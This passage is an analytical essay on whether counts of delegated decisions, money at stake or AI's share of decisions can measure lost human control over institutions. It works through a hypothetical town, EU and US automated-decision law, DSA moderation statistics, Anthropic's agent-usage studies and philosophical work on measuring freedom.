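Dworkin would ask what people want when the choice is one like the sports centre, but not when it concerns racial discrimination. Someone who cared only about his narrower notion of impact could also ignore who set the options, since a vote between two bad candidates can have as much impact as a vote between two good ones.

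Pettit cares how important a choice is because he is chiefly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking freely, moving house and managing one's own affairs. He thinks the law should protect people enough that they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which doesn't require protecting them from every trivial penalty. An official who can stop the payments a family lives on could easily give them such a reason, while one who can delay a parking permit rarely would.

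Pettit and Kolodny would both care whether people can take a decision back. For Pettit, a delegate whom the town can dismiss at any time doesn't hold power at will. Kolodny thinks that inequalities of power are less objectionable if people can readily escape them. Bachrach and Baratz might treat this as part of the question about options, since a decision nobody can reopen is an issue someone has kept off the agenda. A legal right to cancel isn't enough, because people might still be unable to recover control. Boudreaux gives three reasons: the AI systems in charge would have to hand it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex.

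Lukes would insist most on asking about later decisions, because a system that changes what people want affects every choice they make afterwards. Rules also affect later decisions. Handing the council's one vote to the fixed system means that the townspeople can no longer vote to change the rules governing the town's other 102,020 decisions.

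## Does the number of delegated decisions measure lost control?

Counting decisions is the simplest way to measure how much the town has delegated to AI. AI decides 95,000 permits, 1,000 benefit claims and five contracts, which make up 96,005 of the town's 102,021 decisions, or 94.1 percent. A clerk could work this out from the town's records in an afternoon, without estimating any harm or settling the argument between Dahl and Lukes. But she would need to know what counts as one decision, and lawyers, software engineers and philosophers answer that very differently.

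### What the law treats as a decision

Legislators define automated decisions to establish who can demand an explanation or a human review. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

It isn't always obvious where in a process the decision happens. The EU's Court of Justice had to settle this in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), named after a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied unfavorable information, and SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability, while lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise only the lender would have had a duty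 to explain the score, and applicants could have been left without an explanation because only the agency knew how the score worked.

The ruling protects applicants, but it doesn't specify how to count decisions. If three banks refuse the same person because of the same score, an official could defend counting one decision (the score), three (the refusals) or four (both). The choice would matter a lot to a bank that paid a charge per decision, but it doesn't matter to an applicant who wants an explanation.

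Other jurisdictions use different criteria. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human had any meaningful involvement in taking it. The rules that California's privacy regulator finished in September 2025 cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making when a business provides or denies financial services, housing, education, work or health care. Colorado's AI act, as legislators passed it in 2024 before postponing it, also covered systems that were a substantial factor in a decision, even if a person made the final decision, and its list of subjects included insurance and essential government services.

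These definitions give strange results for the town. Under the GDPR, the 1,000 benefit claims count. The 95,000 permits count only if losing a parking permit is a legal or similarly significant effect. The five contract awards don't count, because the bidders are companies and the GDPR protects only people. The total is therefore either 1,000 or 96,000. Under California's rules the total is zero, because they bind businesses and not town halls. Colorado's list would probably have included the benefit claims but not the permits.

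A count based on any of these laws would miss the loss of the council vote. The laws cover decisions about particular people, so a town could hand all its rule-making to AI without adding to the count, because its rules apply to everybody. The laws were written to give rights to individuals, not to measure a society's control over its institutions. We therefore can't measure that control just by counting the decisions that fit a legal definition.

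### One instruction or half a million actions

Engineers can count much smaller units, such as tool calls. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, sampled 998,481 tool calls by AI agents used by Anthropic's customers. Claude, the company's own model, classified each call and judged only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering.

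The researchers chose this unit because they could not reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session of work. They warned that the sample therefore overrepresents jobs with many calls. An agent that edits files 200 times to fix a bug is 200 times as likely to appear in it as an agent that issues one refund.

The 0.8 percent figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If every job took 125 calls and ended with an email to a customer that nobody could unsend, 0.8 percent of calls would be irreversible, but every job would include an irreversible step. Real jobs surely vary more, but we can't tell how much from the sample of calls.

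Anthropic has also used a larger unit, the session, in a study of about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 users of its coding tool, Claude Code. The amount of delegation can vary greatly between sessions. By default, users approve each action, but they can also let Claude Code run without asking. According to the February study, new users did this in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people who had completed 750 sessions did it in over 40 percent. Someone who approves 50 edits one at a time makes 50 decisions. If she turns on automatic approval instead, she could be counted as delegating either one decision or 50.

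The same experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. If so, the number of delegated actions rose without an equal loss of control. Another possible explanation is that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more correction.

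The town has the same difficulty with its permits. Suppose the software processes applications in one nightly batch and performs six actions for each permit, such as checking the address and sending the letter. The table uses the three-euro charge that the expert panel announced without saying what it applied to.

| What the town counts | Number in the year | Bill at 3 euros each |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to let AI handle permits | 1 | 3 euros |
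| Nightly batches | 365 | 1,095 euros |
| Permits that AI grants or refuses | 95,000 | 285,000 euros |
| Actions by the software | 570,000 | 1.71 million euros |

All four rows describe the same delegation. The permit seems the most natural unit, but mainly because applicants think in permits. To measure control, there is a good case for counting instructions, because the council gave them and would have to withdraw them. But the count is then three, one each for permits, benefits and contracts, and it no longer reflects that AI handles 95 percent of the permits and only a quarter of the contracts.

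A stricter definition of a decision might help. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes that organizations reserve the decision record for claims that were unsettled, meaning that neither looking at the object nor mechanically applying an agreed rule would settle them. Other schemes Brandes compares use units as different as a whole automated process, one episode of reasoning by an AI agent, and one design choice by a software team.

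On Brandes's definition, issuing a permit to a resident with the right documents would not be a decision. If nine in ten of the permits that AI handles are like this, AI makes 9,500 permit decisions a year, and the town's total drops from 96,005 to 10,505. This definition is closer to what people usually mean by deciding, and it would stop a simple calculation from counting as a loss of human control. But someone has to judge which cases were really open, and two honest clerks might disagree about thousands of them.

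### Nearly four billion moderation decisions

Online platforms probably provide the largest real count of individual decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to give users a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict something the user posted. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that platforms must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database. In early September 2026, the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days and put the share of fully automated decisions at 43 percent. That is about 1.6 billion automated decisions, or nine million a day.

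This number leaves out most of what moderation software does. If a program examines a thousand posts and removes one, the platform files one statement. It files nothing when it promotes a post to millions of people, because promotion isn't a restriction. The number also includes very simple automation. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) notes that platforms identify terrorist or copyrighted material mainly by matching it against known files. Most people who worry about AI taking decisions away from them don't have this kind of matching in mind.

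A few companies account for most of the total. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping filed 52.2 percent of them, TikTok 17.1 percent and Amazon 10.8 percent. According to *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025), Google Shopping filed about a billion statements in the database's first 100 days, or 67.8 percent of the total, and the clothing retailer Zalando filed nine.

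Google Shopping's statements mostly concern product listings. Maynard concludes in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that almost any sum across platforms in effect measures Google Shopping. In the sample from November 2023, Google Shopping's most common reason for acting was that a seller had put promotional text over a picture, and this reason alone accounts for about 25 million statements in ten days. These could be counted as 25 million decisions, or as one decision about pictures that software applied 25 million times.

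Outsiders can't use Brandes's definition to settle this, because the database has no field that records why a case was open to doubt. The free text rarely helps. Google Shopping used the same standard explanation in 99.5 percent of the statements that Kaushal and colleagues examined. In 18 of the 25 statements that Brandes drew from 25 platforms, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule.

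Platforms also count the same actions differently in the statements they file and in the totals they publish in periodic reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two for actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms in the second half of 2025. The numbers should have matched. Facebook's were close, at 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. YouTube, excluding advertisements, had 170,000 in the database and almost 30 million in its report, about 176 times as many. These discrepancies occurred even though the EU had by then supplied detailed instructions and common templates, so a tax office that asked companies to count their own delegated decisions could expect similar discrepancies.

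### Why the automated share fell

The share of fully automated decisions seems to have fallen far since the database opened in September 2023. In that November's sample, Google Shopping, TikTok, Google Maps and AliExpress made most or all of their decisions fully automatically. Together they filed 72 percent of the statements, so the overall share was probably around 70 percent. By February 2026 the European Commission put it at half, according to heise online's *50 million times right*. In late August the Commission's figure was 42 percent, slightly below September's.

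The records of the largest social media platforms suggest a more ordinary explanation than people taking moderation back from machines. The daily averages below come from the two studies by Trujillo and different colleagues.

| Platform | Statements a day, late 2023 | Statements a day, second half of 2025 | How the platform labels its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1.85 million | 0.92 million | 92 percent fully automated in 2023, 91 percent in 2025 |
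| Facebook | 0.79 million | 1.00 million | 99 percent partly automated in 2023, none fully automated in 2025 |
| Pinterest | 0.60 million | 0.92 million | 98 percent partly automated in 2023, 99 percent in 2025 |

Across the eight largest social platforms, the fully automated share of decisions fell from about half to between a quarter and a third because TikTok filed half as many statements a day while Facebook and Pinterest filed more. TikTok still automated almost exactly the same share of its own decisions. Some of its drop in filings may not reflect fewer decisions, since it filed nothing on 36 days in the second half of 2025 and was often weeks late.

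Social media can't explain the whole change, because shopping platforms file so many of the statements. If Google Shopping still filed more than half of them and still labeled nearly all of its decisions fully automated, the overall share could not be as low as 43 percent, so either its share of statements has shrunk or its labels have changed. A smaller share would fit the fall in the total number of statements. Kamanda's *The Hidden Patterns in 10 Billion Content Moderation Decisions* reported more than 10 billion statements in one earlier six-month period, from only 154 platforms. The eight social platforms filed about 3.5 million statements a day in both late 2023 and late 2025, so the large changes in the total probably came from other platforms.

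The labels are unreliable too. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their periodic reports, yet Trujillo and colleagues found that neither had labeled a single statement fully automated. X labeled nearly all of its decisions as made without automation but reported making them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. The count also depends on whether it includes partly automated decisions. In the first 100 days, about half of the social platforms' decisions were fully automated, but roughly nine in ten were at least partly automated. Papaevangelou and Votta's description of platforms enforcing the vast majority of decisions automatically fits the larger figure much better.

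So the automated share can fall by almost 30 points without anyone regaining control. It could also stay level while people lost control, if platforms stopped letting them overrule the software but kept the same labels.

### Traffic lights and religion

Long before the database, philosophers had a version of this argument about whether freedom can be measured by counting. Taylor (1979), in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*, imagined someone defending communist Albania as a free country. Albania had banned religion but had far fewer traffic lights per person than Britain. Only a minority of Londoners worship in public, while nearly all have to stop at red lights. If we count the individual acts that each country prevents, Albania may well be the freer one. Taylor thought this was absurd, and concluded that we can't compare freedom without judging which purposes matter to people.

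The moderation database allows a similar comparison. In the ten days that Kaushal and colleagues studied, platforms terminated roughly 850,000 accounts. The statements about promotional text on product pictures outnumber these terminations by about thirty to one. Terminations are a small share of the total, but that does not reduce the loss to someone who used her account to run a campaign or keep in touch with her family.

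Economists later showed how little one has to assume to end up counting. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, consider menus of options and ask which menu gives a person more freedom. They state three axioms:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: a menu with only one option gives the same freedom whatever the option is.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu with two options gives more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
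- Independence: if the same new option is added to two menus that lack it, their ranking stays the same.

Each axiom sounds fairly harmless, but the only consistent ranking that satisfies all three is by the number of options. Suppose the options are ways of getting to work. By the indifference axiom, having only a bus is as good as having only a tram. If a bicycle is added to both menus, independence implies that {bus, bicycle} ties with {tram, bicycle}. Similarly, having only a bicycle ties with having only a ferry, so adding a tram to both means that {tram, bicycle} ties with {tram, ferry}. Therefore {bus, bicycle} ties with {tram, ferry}, although the two menus have no options in common. The same reasoning shows that any two menus of the same size tie.

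Larger menus must also rank higher. Monotonicity ranks {bus, tram} above {bus}. Adding a bicycle to both preserves that order, so a menu of three ranks above a menu of two. Repeating these steps extends the result to menus of any finite size.

Pattanaik and Xu found this result too crude to accept, and they doubted the independence axiom. In a standard counterexample, the indifference axiom implies that having only a train gives as much freedom as having only a blue car. If a red car is added to both menus, independence requires another tie, but a train and a car are a more real choice than two cars that differ only in color. The economist Amartya Sen objected to the indifference axiom instead, because being forced to do something dreadful seems less free than being forced to do what one would have chosen anyway.

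Both objections apply to delegated decisions. Let the menu be the decisions that people in a town still make for themselves. Under the indifference axiom, a town that keeps only the decision about a single parking permit would rank the same as a town that keeps only the vote on all the rules. Nobody who cares about control could accept this ranking.

Independence fails for the same reason that the bank in the earlier example couldn't count each delegated loan as a fixed loss of control. Suppose that one town decides its own benefit claims and delegates permits to an AI system, another does the reverse, and we judge them equally in control. Both then regain the right to hear appeals about benefit claims. The town that had delegated its claims gains a check on the AI system that decides them. The other town gains much less, because its officials were already making those decisions, so the two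 towns are no longer equally in control.

### The case for quantity

In *A Measure of Freedom*, Carter (1999) defends the idea that freedom comes in amounts. He argues that freedom has non-specific value, meaning that it is worth having apart from the particular things it lets us do. This is partly because people don't know what they will want in twenty years, so they have reason to keep many options open, including some that look useless now.

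A serious argument for counting decisions that seem trivial is that they may become important later. Parking permits may be boring today, but if a town later wants to close its center to cars, they will be one of the main ways to do it. A measure that gave permits almost no weight would reflect what people thought was important when they designed it.

However, Carter's argument supports measuring how many possibilities people have rather than counting the decisions they delegate. He knew that acts are hard to count, since raising an arm can be one act or a thousand, depending on how finely we describe it. He proposed measuring acts by their physical extent in space and time, and asking which combinations of acts a person could perform together. Physical extent is little help in measuring decisions, because approving a permit and approving a constitution can both take one movement of a finger.

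Counting combinations is more useful. The town can leave each of three services to people or to AI, which makes eight possible arrangements. As long as the council keeps its vote, it can choose any of them. If it gives the vote away, it is left with whichever one the new rule-maker prefers, and the other seven are no longer available. The number of delegated decisions rises only from 96,005 to 96,006, but someone who agreed with Carter that quantity matters could still say that the town had lost most of its control.

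### What the town's total hides

A permit for 50 euros adds as much to the total as a contract for 5 million. Suppose that next year the town takes back 1,000 parking permits from AI and hands it the remaining 15 contracts and the council vote. The number of delegated decisions would fall by about 1 percent, from 96,005 to 95,021, even though AI would now award every large contract and write all the rules.

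The number of delegated decisions doesn't measure lost control, because it doesn't depend on whether outcomes would change if people wanted something else. The total is 95,000 permit decisions whether the software follows the council's instructions or ignores them. The total can even rise while people gain control. If clerks needed a year to adapt to a new parking policy and software applies it overnight, delegating the decisions to software gives the council's wishes more effect.

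The total also doesn't depend on who set the options. If an AI system draws up the shortlist for a contract and an official picks the winner, the town records a human decision. Following the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, we could partly fix this by counting the shortlist as a decision whenever the official draws strongly on it. But then someone has to judge how strongly she does, and it is also hard to tell whether her approval is real.

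A count of delegated decisions also doesn't show how much depends on each decision, as Taylor's traffic lights illustrate, or whether the decision can be reversed. In the two years to February 2026, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures and won 30 percent of these appeals, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A removal that the platform reverses after a day counts the same as one it never reverses. Finally, the decision that shapes all later ones adds only one to the count, if the law or the software counts it at all.

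The ton works partly because we can tell how many tons an act adds. A count of delegated decisions doesn't meet even this condition. The permits alone could count as anything from one unit to 570,000, depending on how we describe them, and a company that paid by the unit would have a reason to prefer the coarsest description.

Counts work much better when the decisions are of one kind and the definition stays fixed. If the number of benefit claims that AI decides rises from 200 to 1,000 in a year, the town knows that something has changed, and the claims are similar enough that the indifference axiom roughly holds for them. For the moderation database, Maynard likewise recommends usually picking one platform before adding anything up. Doing so shows that TikTok's use of automation barely changed while the overall share was falling.

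The town can also use the counts to estimate how much work it would take to check the AI's decisions. If it wants a person to recheck one in 50, it needs 1,900 reviews of permits and 20 of benefit claims a year, and it can hire accordingly. Five contracts are too few to sample at that rate, but a councillor could read them all.

A town that wanted to track the decisions it delegates could therefore publish a count for each type instead of a single total: 95,000 permits, 1,000 benefit claims, five contracts and no council votes. A rise from zero to one in delegated council votes would deserve more attention than any change in the number of permits.

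## Does the money at stake measure lost control?

Counting euros instead of decisions gives a contract more weight than a parking permit in the town's total, and the total no longer depends on how finely anyone divides the work. The permit software allocates the same amount whether we count instructions, permits or software actions. We can also add euros across different kinds of decision, and the town's treasurer already records them.

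AI allocates 4.75 million euros in permits, 5 million in benefits and 25 million in contracts. Together these make up 34.75 million of the town's 115 million, or 30.2 percent, although AI makes 94.1 percent of the decisions. Counting money also gives a more sensible result than counting decisions when the town takes back 1,000 permits but lets AI award every contract and write the rules. AI then makes slightly fewer decisions but allocates far more money, 109.7 million euros or 95.4 percent. The entire increase comes from the contracts, though, and the vote on the rules adds nothing to the total.

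### Spending limits

Many companies let a manager spend up to a certain amount without asking anyone. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) used this limit in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* to study how much authority headquarters leave to plant managers. Their team interviewed plant managers at almost 4,000 manufacturing firms in twelve countries and asked how much each could invest without prior authorization.

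A spending limit describes a permission, so a manager who may invest $50,000 still has that authority in a year when she invests nothing. A town could also use spending limits to describe its software's authority. A system that may award contracts of up to 5 million euros without a signature has more authority than one with a limit of 20,000 euros, even in a year when both award only small contracts.

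A manager who can buy a machine but has no say in what it makes doesn't fully control the factory. Besides the spending limit, Bloom and colleagues therefore considered who decides about hiring a permanent worker, introducing a new product, and sales and marketing. Interviewers scored each of these three answers from 1, if headquarters makes all the decisions, to 5, if the plant manager has complete power. The researchers then put all four answers on a common scale and averaged them, so the spending limit made up only a quarter of the final measure.

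The interviewers also counted authority that managers had in practice but not formally. A manager who needed headquarters to approve a hire could still score 4 if headquarters had never refused, and 3 if it agreed about 80 percent of the time. By contrast, an official who signs whatever an AI system recommends formally allocates the money, but the system has most of the authority.

### Spending on someone else's orders

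Researchers often measure the authority of local and regional governments by their share of public spending. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2016), in *Transparency in Measurement*, object that a government can spend a lot without deciding much. In 1978, local and regional governments handled 34.4 percent of public spending in South Korea, which was highly centralized under military rule. In Malaysia, elected governments with real power over policy handled only 17.2 percent. By the spending measure, South Korea's local and regional governments would have had twice as much authority as Malaysia's.

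Niedzwiecki, Osterkatz and colleagues (2018), in *The RAI travels to Latin America*, explain that central governments often both provide the money and dictate how to spend it. Uruguay's departments spent a larger share of government money than Bolivia's (15.4 percent compared with 7.2 percent) but had less authority over taxes.

Both groups of researchers prefer the Regional Authority Index, which scores regional governments on ten aspects of their legal power, including whether the central government can veto their decisions, whether they can set taxes, and whether they can block constitutional changes. The correlation between the index and the spending share is 0.60, so spending accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the index between countries. The spending share can also miss changes over time. Shair-Rosenfield, Marks and Hooghe (2014) found that regional authority had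 risen markedly in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand since the 1970s, without a matching change in spending.

The town's benefit software is another case where the money at stake may not measure lost control. The software pays out 5 million euros however the council writes the rules. But it has little authority of its own if the rules fix exactly who gets how much, and a good deal more if the rules require it to help people "in hardship".

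Spending shares can also change when authority doesn't. Hooghe and colleagues cite a World Bank comparison in which American states and localities spend a smaller share of public money than their Swiss counterparts, but a larger share if defense and interest payments are left out. A country that buys more fighter jets therefore looks more centralized, even if its regions keep all their powers. Similarly, if the town's officials awarded an additional contract for a 100-million-euro bridge, AI's share of the money would fall from 30.2 to 16.2 percent, even though AI would still make all the decisions it made before.

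### Who controls the revenue of large companies?

*The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) attempts to measure shareholders' control in money. It starts with 43,060 transnational companies from a 2007 business database, then traces their shareholders, those shareholders' own shareholders, and the firms in which the companies held shares. The resulting network contains 600,508 companies and shareholders, with about a million ownership links.

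They then had to convert ownership into control. Under their main rule, anyone with more than half of a company's shares controls all of it, and the other shareholders control none of it. Finally, they added up the annual revenue of the companies that each owner controls, directly or through other companies:

cᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ(vⱼ + cⱼ)

Here Cᵢⱼ is 1 if owner i controls company j and 0 otherwise, vⱼ is company j's revenue, and cⱼ is the revenue that company j controls through its own shareholdings.

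Suppose Alder owns 60 percent of Birch, which owns 51 percent of Cedar. Birch has revenue of 200 million euros and Cedar has 100 million. Birch controls Cedar's 100 million. Alder controls Birch and, through it, Cedar, so Alder's total is 300 million. If revenue were counted in proportion to ownership, Alder would have only about 151 million, made up of 60 percent of Birch's revenue and 30.6 percent of Cedar's.

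The supplement to Vitali and colleagues' paper reports that 147 companies in a tightly connected core held 38.37 percent of the control over the revenue of transnational companies. Of these, 115 were financial institutions. The result hardly changed when they replaced the majority rule with other ways of assigning control. If control is proportional to shares, 151 core companies hold 39.5 percent, and if large shareholders get extra weight, 122 hold 37.3 percent.

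The 147 companies' 38 percent is a share of control over the revenue of transnational companies, not over the world economy. It leaves out government spending and most small businesses. The total used to calculate that share also counts some revenue more than once. In the example, Alder has 300 million euros of control and Birch has 100 million, which makes 400 million of control over 300 million of revenue.

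Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020) make double counting one of their two main criticisms in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*. Vitali and colleagues had already corrected a worse form, which arises when companies own shares in one another in a circle. In their illustration, six firms are worth one unit each, but the uncorrected formula gives one of them control over 54 units. The correction reduces this to about 3.7, but an owner and an intermediary can still both get credit for the same company.

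The other criticism is that the majority rule misses scattered shares that one owner can combine. Suppose a shareholder owns 30 percent of a company and also controls a subsidiary that owns another 25 percent. Together, the two holdings carry 55 percent of the votes, enough to win. But neither holding is a majority, so the rule counts the shareholder as having no control over the company.

Mizuno and colleagues instead used a voting-power index for shareholders, with data from 2016. Seven of their 20 most powerful shareholders were governments, with China's in first place. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, ranked first when they counted only the shares it held directly, but 31,340th when they took account of who owned BlackRock. The index can't be the only reason their ranking differs from the earlier one, because China's government still came first and the largest asset managers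 were still far from the top when they applied the older majority rule to their own data. Some of the difference probably comes from the newer data and from the choice of which shareholders to rank.

Neither measure shows whether owners use their power. Vitali and colleagues acknowledged a debate about whether financial institutions exert the control their shares give them, and they knew of no study showing that the core had ever acted as a bloc. Their measure also leaves out what a company's managers decide within their own business. Walmart was one of the largest companies by revenue, but its score was zero because it owned no shares in other transnational companies.

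### Budget and stake

All of these measures count the full budget or revenue as the decision-maker's influence. But if influence is the difference someone can make to an outcome, it depends on how differently the decision could have turned out. A decision's stake is how much better the best available option is than the worst.

Suppose the town has already agreed to build a school for 5 million euros, and the best bid is worth only 100,000 euros more than the worst. Choosing the worst bid would cost the town 100,000 euros, since it gets a school either way. By contrast, someone with a valid benefit claim worth 5,000 euros loses all of it if the town refuses the claim. The table treats every contract like the school's and counts the full amount of each permit and benefit claim as at stake. Its amounts are in millions of euros.

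| Kind of decision | Budget AI decides | Town's total budget | Stake AI decides | Town's total stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 95,000 × 50 euros = 4.75 | 5 | 4.75 | 5 |
| Benefit claims | 1,000 × 5,000 euros = 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Contract awards | 5 × 5 million euros = 25 | 100 | 5 × 100,000 euros = 0.5 | 2 |
| Total | 34.75 | 115 | 10.25 | 17 |

AI decides 30.2 percent of the total budget but 60.3 percent of the total stake (10.25 of 17 million euros). Which delegation matters most also depends on the measure. Contracts make up 72 percent of the budget that AI decides but only 5 percent of the stake. A town that wanted to take back control would start with the contracts if it looked at budgets, and with the benefit claims if it looked at stakes.

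The stake is closer than the budget to what we mean by influence, and it can capture some agenda control. Suppose 15 bids for a contract with a 5 million euro budget differ in worth by up to 1 million euros, but an AI system shortlists only three, which differ by 100,000. If we measure by budget, the official who picks the winner decides 5 million euros and the system decides nothing. If we measure by stake, she decides 100,000 euros, and the system decided much of the remaining 900,000 when it drew up the shortlist.

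Stakes are much harder to measure than budgets. The town's accounts record the price of the winning bid, but not how well the losing bidders would have built the school. If the bids for each contract differed by 1 million euros instead of 100,000, AI would decide 14.75 million of 35 million euros, or 42.1 percent. Someone has to judge which difference is right, and if the town relies on an AI system to evaluate bids, it may have to ask that system how much the system's own choices matter.

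The answer also depends on whose gains and losses we count. The town can lose 100,000 euros by picking the wrong builder, but a builder can gain or lose a contract worth 5 million. This is one reason companies sometimes pay bribes for contracts even when the public would hardly notice who won. Counting in euros also treats unequal losses as equal. If a family with no other income loses a 5,000-euro benefit, that counts the same as 100 drivers each losing a 50-euro permit.

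Much of the work that people delegate has no budget, so researchers have to estimate its value. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates who made each decision in a session with the company's coding tool, and also what the work would have cost on a freelance marketplace. The company calibrated the price estimates against real job postings. The average value of a session rose by 27 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. Users spent less of their time fixing broken code by the end of that period, but this shift can't explain the whole increase, because the value of the fixing sessions themselves rose by about 32 percent.

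Anthropic warns that the estimates are coarse and that readers should use them to compare tasks over time, not as literal dollar values. The estimates are also a poor measure of the money at stake because a freelancer's price reflects the labor involved. A programmer might charge 200 euros to correct the town's benefits formula, but a mistake in the formula could affect 10 million euros of payments. If AI makes programming cheaper, current freelance prices may also fall while people delegate as much as before.

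### Albania's AI minister

Awarding public contracts usually involves few decisions and a lot of money. If the town let AI award all 20 contracts and do nothing else, AI would make 0.02 percent of the town's decisions but allocate 87 percent of its budget.

Albania seems to have gone furthest in this direction, at least in name. In September 2025 it introduced Diella, an AI "minister" meant to fight corruption in public procurement. The news site 24 Orë reported in November 2026 that Diella, still called a minister, had presented a new centralized purchasing system in a video message (*Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Prime Minister Edi Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella (24 Orë, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

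The government describes a much smaller role for AI than the title suggests. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, reports that when the new system was presented, technology was to support every step while people would still make the decisions. The agency's undated *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year. This suggests that AI was doing little of the work when she spoke.

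If the government's description is accurate, Diella makes no spending decisions on its own, however large the contracts are. Crediting it with the entire procurement budget would then repeat the mistake about South Korea's local governments. But the amount it effectively controls could be well above zero if officials nearly always accept its advice, and we can't infer how often they reject it from a statement that humans decide.

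ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme. If a system like Diella did award contracts, their total value in euros would be the same whether it assessed bids fairly or its makers had rigged it to favour their friends.

### What money leaves out or counts twice

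The town's vote on the rules has no budget of its own. If we value it at zero, the town can give it to AI without changing AI's 30.2 percent share. We could instead value it at 115 million euros, because the rules govern all of the town's spending. The total would then be 230 million, and giving AI the vote would raise its share to 65.1 percent. But this counts every euro twice, once when somebody makes the rules and again when somebody applies them.

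Estimating how much money depends on the vote is more reasonable. If the best rules were worth 3 million euros a year more than the worst, giving AI the vote would raise AI's stake from 10.25 million to 13.25 million of the 20 million euros, or from 51.3 to 66.3 percent. But residents and commuters disagree about which parking rules are best, and many rules aren't mainly about money. Hooghe and colleagues make a similar objection to spending shares. Criminal law and business regulation can change a society a great deal, but citizens and companies bear most of the costs, so little of the cost appears in the government's budget.

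Double counting is also a problem within a single purchase. Suppose one AI system estimates the cost of a 5-million-euro contract, another draws up the shortlist, a third picks the winner and a fourth approves the payment. If we credit each system with the full budget, we would conclude that the town delegated 20 million euros of spending on this one contract. National accountants avoid a similar error by counting only the value that each business adds, so they don't count the flour in a loaf of bread once at the mill and again at the bakery.

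The town could try to do the same by dividing the stake among the steps, as with the shortlist. This is difficult if several systems can each stop the contract. For example, if one system checks the budget, another checks the law, and either can veto a school that everybody needs, then the school's whole value is at stake in each check. The two stakes add up to twice the school's value, and there is no obvious way to divide that value between the checks.

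A total in euros also doesn't show how many suppliers the town depends on. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a country that goes from two trading partners to one. Its total trade may be the same, but it is much more vulnerable. Likewise, the town delegates 34.75 million euros whether three companies supply its AI systems or only one does. With a single supplier, one dispute could disrupt permits, benefits and contracts at the same time.

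A small purchase can determine later decisions about much larger sums. Suppose the town pays 40,000 euros for benefit software that stores its records in a format no other program can read. Measured by budget, this purchase counts as much as 800 parking permits, though it may settle how the town handles 10 million euros of claims every year. We could add the later effects to the stake, but we would have to predict what future officials would have chosen if they had been free to switch software. We would also have to avoid counting the same claims again in later years.

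Even perfect figures for the stakes wouldn't show whether people can change the outcome. AI's share of the stake is 10.25 million euros whether or not its software follows the council's wishes, and whether the council can switch it off tomorrow or has signed a ten-year contract. Spending limits are more useful here, provided the council can still lower them. If the council limited its AI systems to awards of 20,000 euros, the town's officials would have to decide all 20 contracts themselves.

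## Does AI's share of decisions measure lost control?

AI's share of the town's decisions, 94.1 percent, has an advantage over the count of 96,005 because it doesn't depend on the town's size. If the town doubled in size and still divided its work between software and officials in the same way, the count would double but the share wouldn't change. The share also describes more directly than the count what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, which is that people will play a smaller and smaller part in running society.

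Calculating a share also requires researchers to know both how many decisions AI makes and how many people make, and people rarely log theirs.

### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions is probably the most direct measurement. The company had an AI model list all the meaningful decisions in each session, classify each as planning or execution, and attribute it to Claude or the user. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions include which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

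For example, a shop owner might ask Claude for a program that texts her when fewer than ten boxes of an item are left. She decides what the program is for and when it should send a message, and Claude chooses the programming language and writes the code.

We can't combine the two averages into one human share without knowing how many decisions of each kind a session contains. If a session has 10 planning decisions and 90 execution decisions, the user makes 7 of the first and 18 of the second, or 25 percent of the total. If it has 50 of each, she makes 35 and 10, or 45 percent. In general, if a fraction p of the decisions are about planning, the human share is

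0.2 + 0.5p

which can be anything from 20 to 70 percent. The value of p depends on how finely the model divides the work, so the trouble with what counts as one decision comes back in a new place.

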